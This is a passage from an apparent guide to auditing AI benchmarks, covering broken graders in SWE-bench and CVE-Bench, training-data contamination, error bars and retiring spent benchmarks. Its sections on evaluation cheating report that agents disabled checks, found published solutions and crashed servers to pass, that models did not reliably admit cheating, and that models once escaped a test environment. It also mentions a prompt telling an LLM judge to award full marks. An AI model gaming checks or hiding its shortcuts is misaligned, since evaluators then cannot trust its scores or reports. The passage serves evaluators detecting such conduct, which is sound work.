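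Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one of its attacks, a database pauses if a guess about hidden data is correct, so the delays reveal the data. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a request, even where it never ran. This inflated the results by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this one suspiciously often in trial runs, and Zhu and colleagues found that the agents could reach the server directly. Blocking direct access reduced success by 10%.

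Zhu had led the development of CVE-Bench, so even an experienced builder had missed both faults. This is good evidence that systematic checking finds real errors, but weaker evidence for this particular checklist, because nobody compared it with an equally careful review done without a checklist.

### SWE-bench Verified and the 138 hard tasks

SWE-bench gives a model a report of a real software bug and the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that will grade it. Those tests come mostly from the human programmers' fix. They check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

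OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early audit of SWE-bench, in which 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that might reject valid patches. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with OpenAI having removed impossible tasks.

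The screening still missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

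In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails.

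In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and impossible tasks are bound to be common among those. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 41% without some way around the tests, yet the best score in February 2026 was 80.9%.

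More than 82 tasks could be flawed, because the engineers didn't review the other 362. Those tasks' tests can't be rejecting every solution, since o3 consistently passed them, but they might be accepting bad ones. Even 82 is a lot, given that three developers had approved every task in the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

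### Tests that accept wrong patches

People who audit only the tasks that models fail will mostly find graders that are too strict. The 2024 screening had a similar gap because developers rated every task for tests that were too strict, but could report tests that were too lenient only in a free-form comment.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checked all 500 tasks for lenient tests. It generated new tests for code that the existing ones never ran, and it created plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. Of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests, 19.78% failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

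Slides for *SWE-ABS* analyse 100 of the rejected patches. In 46%, the logic was wrong but still passed the original tests. Another 29% fixed the main case and missed related parts of the program. The rest confused types of data or failed at boundary values, such as empty inputs.

Other estimates of how often wrong patches pass vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) counted tasks instead of patches and found that 28.5% of a sample of 49 had tests that accepted at least one wrong patch. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, models scored about 14 points higher on the ones with weak tests. Weak tests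 may explain this gap, although those tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

A more thorough search will find more wrong patches, which probably explains part of the variation in the estimates. But the new tests in a study like Yu and colleagues' can be too strict, so some of the patches they reject may be correct. Still, by every estimate, the original tests accept some wrong patches.

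Auditing only failures biases a score upward. Suppose the baker benchmark's grader passes a model on 164 of the 200 questions, or 82%. The developers recheck the 36 failures, find 8 correct answers among them, and raise the score to 86%. If the grader also passed 8 wrong answers, the correct score is still 82%. The bias is worse if a company rechecks only its own model's failures, because rival models don't get the same corrections. Rechecking a random sample of passes and failures from several models avoids both problems.

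### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew that advice on 8 July, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts, then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing any of the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

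Some of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required details the instructions never mentioned. In other tasks, the instructions contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one whose instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two. OpenAI also found tests that were too weak. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the AI agents did in only 4.1%, so agents may be worse at noticing what a test doesn't check.

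Models can pass some broken tasks. Leading models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or, as later became clear, copied the human fix from the project's history. Removing the broken tasks could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

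The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the automated filter hadn't flagged. If the filter missed many weak tests, the true share of broken tasks is above 30%.

### A rival benchmark

Datacurve criticised SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. In May 2026 the company introduced a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and published an audit of both. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve chose 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. It then used an LLM judge to determine whether each patch worked, and compared the judge's verdict with the benchmark's.

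| | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Errors of this size would also make models look more alike. If the error rates are the same for every model, then

measured score = true score × (1 − share of correct patches rejected) + (1 − true score) × share of wrong patches accepted

At the error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a model that truly solves 80% of tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 50% would score about 42%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about 20.

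The formula can't be exactly right, because it implies that a perfect model would score only 76%, and leading models have reached 80.3%. The 30 sampled tasks may have been worse than average, or the strongest models may be better at satisfying overly strict tests. Datacurve also benefits if people think less of SWE-Bench Pro. Its results depend on an LLM judge that could be wrong, but the judge almost always agreed with DeepSWE's graders, so its verdicts weren't random.

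OpenAI's audit supports Datacurve's general conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro, although OpenAI isn't neutral either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored just 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent's overall score in the coding index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 65 to 76 when the firm replaced that benchmark with DeepSWE. But OpenAI's engineers found faults in specific tasks, and other people can check them.

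DeepSWE is better designed in that it does not reuse tests that programmers wrote for one particular fix. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's 113 tasks are original and that its hand-written graders check what a program does, not how it is written. The benchmark still had errors when it was released. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran every reference solution, the builders' own correct answer, through the benchmark's grader, and four of the 113 failed.

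Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were inconsistent or the software had changed. The check took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so Datacurve could easily have run it before release. Kim's own first run had failed all 113 tasks because the test machine was missing a piece of software. A fault that affects every task usually comes from the shared set-up, and auditors should rule out set-up problems before they blame the benchmark.

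### A procedure for checking items

Builders can use these audits' findings to check a new benchmark. The checks that take the least work come first, so that experts don't spend time on faults a program can find.

1. Run the reference solution for every item through the grader. If it fails, something is wrong with the solution, the grader or the environment. Builders should repeat this check after release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that it caught every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on command-line work, that had broken because outside software or websites had changed.

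2. Run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero, or close to it. If it scores 38%, as on τ-bench, the builders need to change the grader or the tasks. They should also try an agent that gives the same answer every time and one that lists every possible answer.

3. Collect several correct solutions from people who have seen only the instructions. A reference solution can't reveal that the grader is too strict, because builders often write the grader to fit it. Three programmers working separately on the diagram task would probably have chosen three different function names, and the fault would have been obvious. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes a similar thought experiment, in which an auditor imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most could write something the tests accept.

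4. Write some wrong solutions that look right. This is the opposite check, for graders that are too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, new tests for code that the old ones never ran raised the number of strengthened tasks only from 190 to 198. Tests designed to catch wrong patches raised it to 251.

5. Have experts review the instructions, answer and grader together. At least two should work independently and record their judgements before they see each other's or an AI system's. They should look for tests that are too lenient as well as ones that are too strict.

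6. Run a pilot with several models, then read some of the passes as well as the failures. An item that strong models fail and weak models pass deserves a close look, and so does one that every model fails for the same reason.

The first four checks take a few minutes for the baker question. The grader should accept "25", "25 rolls" and "twenty-five", and reject an empty answer, "somewhere between 20 and 25" and "167", the result of adding the 71 rolls instead of subtracting them. For a task that takes a programmer two days, the third check alone could take more work than the rest of the procedure. In that case, builders could collect independent solutions for a random sample of items and use them to estimate how many graders are too strict.

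There is good evidence that most of these checks find real faults, because the audits used them to do so. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on new benchmarks to see how many faults remain.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

An LLM judge needs its own validation, since its mistakes affect every item it grades. For example, the judge in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, accepted empty replies as correct on the tasks that have no answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting evidence of a judge's accuracy, its consistency when grading the same item twice, and its agreement with people.

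To collect this evidence, builders could take a few hundred responses from several models and have at least two people grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. The builders should report how often the people disagreed and have them settle their disagreements. If two experts agree on only 80% of the responses, the grading instructions are probably too vague, and a better judge won't fix that.

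A judge can agree with people on most responses and still be useless. If 180 of 200 responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time, but it also accepts all 20 wrong responses. Builders should therefore report separately how often the judge accepts wrong responses and how often it rejects correct ones. They should also compare these error rates across models, because a judge that favors one model's style can change the ranking.

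Comparing two AI judges with each other does not replace comparing one with people. Buchanan and colleagues had several language models decide whether each of 89 tasks was flawed. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict on 69 of them, a kappa of 0.55. Two stronger systems, Claude Code and Codex, reached a kappa of 0.80 when they also had to name the type of fault. As Buchanan and colleagues point out, these figures measure consistency rather than correctness, since two models could agree because they make the same mistake.

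Builders should also try to fool the judge, for example with an empty response, a long and confident wrong answer, or a response that tells the judge to give full marks. Earlier research cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing* found that a judge's verdict can depend on an answer's length and position, and on the order of the grading criteria. Grading the same responses again with the order shuffled will show how much order affects the verdicts. Builders who later switch judges need to repeat the comparison with people.

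### The cost of expert review

Expert review takes a lot of work. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench required about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the 138 hard tasks needed at least 828 reviews, and the engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro did 1,430. According to Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about 267 hours for 89 tasks.

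Even so, Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of those 89 tasks needed repair. Twelve had broken after release, so no earlier review could have caught those faults. In 16 tasks, the grader did not match the instructions. One grader required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, a requirement that was missing from the instructions.

Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores changed by up to 12 points. An agent that scored 60% before the repairs would typically score about 64.5% afterwards, but the two weakest agents did worse, partly because some repairs made the grading stricter. The ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. The repairs would hardly matter to someone choosing between a very good agent and a poor one, but they would matter more to someone comparing two agents with similar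 scores or relying on the score itself.

AI auditors can reduce the work, but they make too many mistakes to replace people. The AI workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of repairs, and missed eight others on the list (57.1% precision and 71.4% recall). These figures may overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list.

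In *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults that an AI auditor had reported after reading the tasks. The auditor also seems to have missed many faults. It found major ones in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 85 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro, far fewer than OpenAI's engineers did. The two teams defined faults differently, but reading a task also reveals less than watching models attempt it. When the auditor also had records of models' attempts, it found major faults in 8.5% more tasks on average across eight benchmarks.

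*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes that a single review isn't enough over a benchmark's lifetime, and proposes automated audits before release. A sensible approach is to run the cheap checks and an AI audit on every item, then have experts examine the flagged items and a random sample of the rest. Benchmark builders need the random sample to estimate how many faults the AI auditor missed, though it is easy to skip when money is short.

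Buchanan and colleagues ran their audit workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. The collection's own team then reviewed all 34 by hand. The workflow had flagged 14 tasks, and the team confirmed 12 of them. The team also found faults that the workflow had missed, including a wrong answer in the key, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers.

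## Leaked answers, shortcuts and outdated benchmarks

A benchmark with sound items and a sound grader can still give a misleading score if the answers were in the model's training data or the model found them during the test. Reviewing the items won't reveal either problem.

### How answers reach a model

AI companies collect training data from the same websites that host public benchmarks, their solutions, and discussions of both. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the word "contamination" more broadly than most researchers do. They describe five routes by which a model can get an answer without using the ability under test.

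| Route | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The baker question and its answer are in the training data | Keep the items private, or filter them out of the data |
| Derivative | The developers took the question from a published workbook, and the workbook is in the training data | Check where the items come from, or write ones that combine several sources |
| Temporal | The question asks for a forecast of bread prices, and the model trained on later news | Ask about events that are still undecided when training ends |
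| Distributional | The training data has thousands of problems about trays and rolls | Vary the items and compare scores |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer during the test | Isolate the test and read the logs |

Keeping a test set private keeps its questions out of training data, but not the published material they were based on. If doctors build a secret benchmark from published case reports, a model trained on those reports may recognise the cases without having seen the questions.

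Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in what the model does.

### Asking a model to reproduce the test

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether three models had memorized SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

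OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, human fix and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed. Whenever it found strong contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

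All three models had memorized some tasks in detail. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given part of a sentence from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score, so nobody can use the probe to correct the scores. The models may have learned the fixes from the public code projects without seeing the benchmark, in which case keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented this.

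*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a simpler probe on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model got a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's whole question, any options and the correct answer, none of which had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

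The study also recalculated the scores, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh to estimate ability. On GSM8K, it cut ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but those figures imply that the model got about 86% of the unleaked items right. Either the leak added only a few points to the original score, or ERNIE had also seen many of the remaining items and the probe missed them.

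A model can reproduce benchmark text without having memorized it. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of it. Researchers need a comparison set to measure how much a model can guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% for files outside it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had three models fill in a missing wrong option in multiple-choice questions. The models succeeded far more often on existing benchmarks than on new questions, but they guessed some of the new options too.

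A negative result is harder to interpret, because a model can benefit from items that it never recites. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful patches with the original programmers' and found little similarity, but an agent might remember the idea behind a fix and write different code. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing memory tests could detect almost no evidence of contamination in advanced reasoning models, even after extensive training on test items with worked solutions, so a developer could probably hide contamination deliberately.

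### Comparing old items with new ones

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new items of the same kind. In 2024, researchers tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems written to resemble GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that the researchers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop.

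A lower score on new problems than on GSM8K doesn't by itself prove memorisation. The new problems might be harder in a way that nobody controlled for, or the models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without having trained on its items.

*VeRA* (2026) repeated the comparison on 16 models, using automatically generated variants that require the same computation on new inputs. The average GSM8K score was 0.35 points higher on the variants, and 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on them. These models evidently didn't need to remember the original answers. *VeRA* also included a hard, little-used benchmark as a control. If scores drop on a popular benchmark but not on an obscure one of similar difficulty, the new inputs probably didn't cause the drop.

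Results for coding agents are less reassuring. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from Datacurve's DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two agents on both versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may be overfitted to familiar tasks, as the paper concludes, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder. Giving both versions to programmers who had seen neither would help show whether they did.

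Variants like these can also miss contamination. If a model has learned to subtract the last number in any problem about trays and rolls, changing the numbers won't expose this shortcut. Angulo and colleagues suggest that before scoring, evaluators choose a set of changes, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant extra sentences, and then report the scores on the original and changed items together.

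Another test compares a model's scores on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Competitions that set new problems every year are a convenient source of items. A sharp drop in scores after the cutoff suggests that the model memorized the earlier problems, but the later ones may be harder. Testing several models with different cutoffs helps, because a change in difficulty would affect all of them at the same date. The method also depends on cutoffs that companies report and outsiders can't check. It misses new problems that follow an old template, as well as answers that an agent looks up during the test.

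### Keeping test items out of training data

Canary strings, the unique markers that identify benchmark files, are easy to add but work only if AI companies filter files containing them out of training data. They are easily lost, because someone who posts the baker question on a forum is unlikely to copy the canary too. OpenAI also recommends password protection. A password or encryption keeps automated collectors from reading the file, but any user who opens it can repost the contents.

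Keeping items private is stronger protection. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, publishes its method and 30 items and holds back 112. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items than on the private ones. The paper points out that this comparison does not test for contamination, since the public items could have been harder to begin with and then leaked.

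Private questions can leak when evaluators use them. If a model runs on its company's own servers, evaluators have to send the questions there. They can ask the company not to keep the questions, but may be unable to check whether it did.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) avoids this by testing models on unpublished data in a closed environment. According to the road map from NIST (2026), organisations provide the datasets with a task for each, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. AITE launched in July 2026 with results from one model and three tests, which involve quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that the first evaluations would start in August.

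Blind testing of this kind is probably the best protection against direct leaks, but participation is voluntary and the programme is still tiny. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Unpublished data may also come from published sources, so answers can still leak through those sources.

Developers can also replace the items regularly. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates them, so that anyone can make a fresh set. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a model that scores 82% on the spring version and 85% on the autumn version may not have improved. To find out, the developers would have to run some of the same models on both versions, or include the same private items in both.

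### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping a benchmark's items secret makes it harder to check. Outsiders found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and the failing reference solutions in DeepSWE by inspecting the tasks and running the graders. If the items are secret, users have to trust that someone competent has done these checks.

For most benchmarks, publishing a random sample of the items and keeping the rest private is a good compromise. Readers can judge the wording and grading of the sample, and use its error rate to estimate the error rate of the private items. The sample has to be random because developers would otherwise be tempted to publish their best items. Developers can also publish a hash of the private items, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When they later release the items, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones used in the benchmark.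 A hash doesn't show whether the items are good, so an outside auditor should also get confidential access to the full set.

Similar arrangements work for agents' logs, which can reveal test items and trade secrets. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing the logs for a representative subset of tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. It also proposes a public register of each benchmark's known faults, because reports of them are now scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

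Evaluators can also disclose more about contamination without revealing any items. Angulo and colleagues offer a form that records, for each of the five routes, whether the evaluator controlled it. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, because an outsider often can't know what a model was trained on. They had two readers look for this information in 38 existing documents, including benchmark papers and companies' reports on new models. Only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five routes. The readers often disagreed about what counted, especially for answers that agents acquire during a test, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

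### How agents pass without solving the task

An agent with tools has more ways to get around a task than a model that only answers questions. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a 2025 CAISI report by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what evaluators meant to measure and how they implemented it. A model can cheat under this definition without intending to deceive or even breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* to the report explains that a score loses its meaning when the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

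CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for two problems. One was solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer. The other was grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs where this led to a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
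| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without really fixing the bug, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Crashed the target server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. Most are too small to matter much, but 4.8% is large enough to matter. If a model passes 20% of its attempts, and 4.8% of all its attempts are passes of this kind, those passes make up almost a quarter of its score.

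Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI's report mentions that Scale AI saw scores fall by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Agents try shortcuts far more often than the shortcuts work. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none of the guesses worked. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but this had no effect because the grader restores the tests before scoring.

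Newer models still try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it tested on hacking tasks did so. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure can't be compared with CAISI's because it includes failed attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability alone.

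### Isolation, internet access and logs

The most direct defence is to remove the opportunity to cheat. Evaluators can delete code histories and leftover solution files from the test environment, keep agents from editing anything the grader uses, and add hidden checks with different values. They can also cut off internet access, but agents may have it in real use. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. It decided to run coding tests fully offline and to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

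Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a test environment, and recommend monitoring the environment's boundaries separately.

Clear rules also help if evaluators enforce them; otherwise they only put the models that follow them at a disadvantage. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further information about a vulnerability, even though human researchers normally download the program's source code. The new rules allow downloading the source code and state that crashing the server without exploiting that vulnerability counts as a failure.

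Evaluators need to read the logs to find out whether a model cheated, because asking the model is not enough. In AISI's experiments, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either.

An evaluation can produce thousands of long logs, too many for people to read. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes using several language models to review each log. CAISI gave the models the intended solution, the original grade and a list of known shortcuts with examples. Each model gave a confidence level and listed the messages to check, and people checked every case of successful cheating in the results. CAISI found it useful to start with models that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that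 no model flagged.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests manually reading a sample of logs from successful runs that were suspiciously short, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Evaluators should also read some randomly chosen logs, since a clever shortcut may not look unusual.

Reading logs also uncovers ordinary mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the worked examples in one of the official agents for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included actual test items. The team noticed this only after it had finished evaluating the agent.

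Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-bench's airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50. People checked the faults and confirmed they were real. When the researchers removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that models solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The size of that jump is mostly due to which tasks they removed. The figures imply that models had solved only 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts, and removing half of a test nearly doubles the average if models almost never pass that half.

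The same logs showed differences that did not appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about the same share of tasks consistently, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy, which would matter to an airline.

Some people object that evaluators should spend the money on better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut. To the objection that a success should count however the agent achieved it, they reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what happens elsewhere. An agent that copies an old fix from a project's history won't be able to do that for a new bug. They accept that language models make mistakes when reading logs, but argue that spotting one behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. That seems right for shortcuts evaluators already know about,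 but less certain for new ones.

### When a benchmark is spent

A benchmark can also become useless because models have mastered it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation, where the top models' scores are bunched near the highest achievable score, from stagnation, where they are bunched lower down. To measure how closely the scores are bunched, they compare the best score with the fifth best:

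R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gaps between their scores grow. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for a high index.

The share of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of items, rather than the number itself, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the top five models get between 198 and 200 of the 200 baker questions right. The index is then 0.87 (high), but it would be 0.13 (low) with the actual number of items. They report that only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same category after this change, although the order of the benchmarks remains similar. The order is therefore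 more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

They also found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Keeping items private also can't stop scores from bunching near the top when models have really improved, and saturation of that kind is good news.

Maintainers should suspect that a benchmark no longer measures progress among leading models if their scores stay within the margin of error over several releases. They should then check whether most of the remaining failures come from faulty items. If so, scores have reached their real ceiling, which may be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified showed several warning signs. Its best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, many of the unsolved tasks had defective tests, and leading models had memorized some of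 the answers. The benchmark could still be useful for comparing much weaker models, as long as they have not seen the answers.

Akhtar and colleagues want developers to decide, when they design a benchmark, what the criteria for revising or retiring it will be. This makes it harder to keep a benchmark going just because people cite it. When maintainers revise a benchmark, they should publish a new version number, a list of the changed items with reasons, and the scores of several models on both versions. They should also keep the old logs. After users discovered that agents could find fixes in SWE-bench's code histories, they used the published logs to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

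When maintainers retire a benchmark, they should publish:

- the date, the version and the evidence behind the decision
- the final scores with their uncertainty, and whether any use remains, such as testing small models
- the known faults, including any signs of contamination
- the private items and their answers, unless a successor still uses them or they contain sensitive information
- a recommended replacement, with the results of an audit of it

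The audit matters because a replacement can have the same problems, as SWE-Bench Pro did.

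## How many items and runs a comparison needs

Even with sound items and no leaked answers, a benchmark score depends partly on which items the developers happened to write and how the model happened to answer them on that run. Using more items reduces the effect of both.

### The error in a single score

The statistics behind error bars are old, but few benchmark papers use them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave an early account of how to apply them to language models. Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar items. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake. If every answer is simply right or wrong,

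standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, so the score on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

The formula accounts for chance in both which items were drawn and how the model answered them, because both affect the scores when a model answers each item in a random set once. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys or a prompt that happens to suit one model.

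The formula is also unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model gets all 20 items right, the standard error is zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes a line or two of code in standard software. For 20 right answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. With 500 items, the choice of method hardly matters.

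### Items that come in groups

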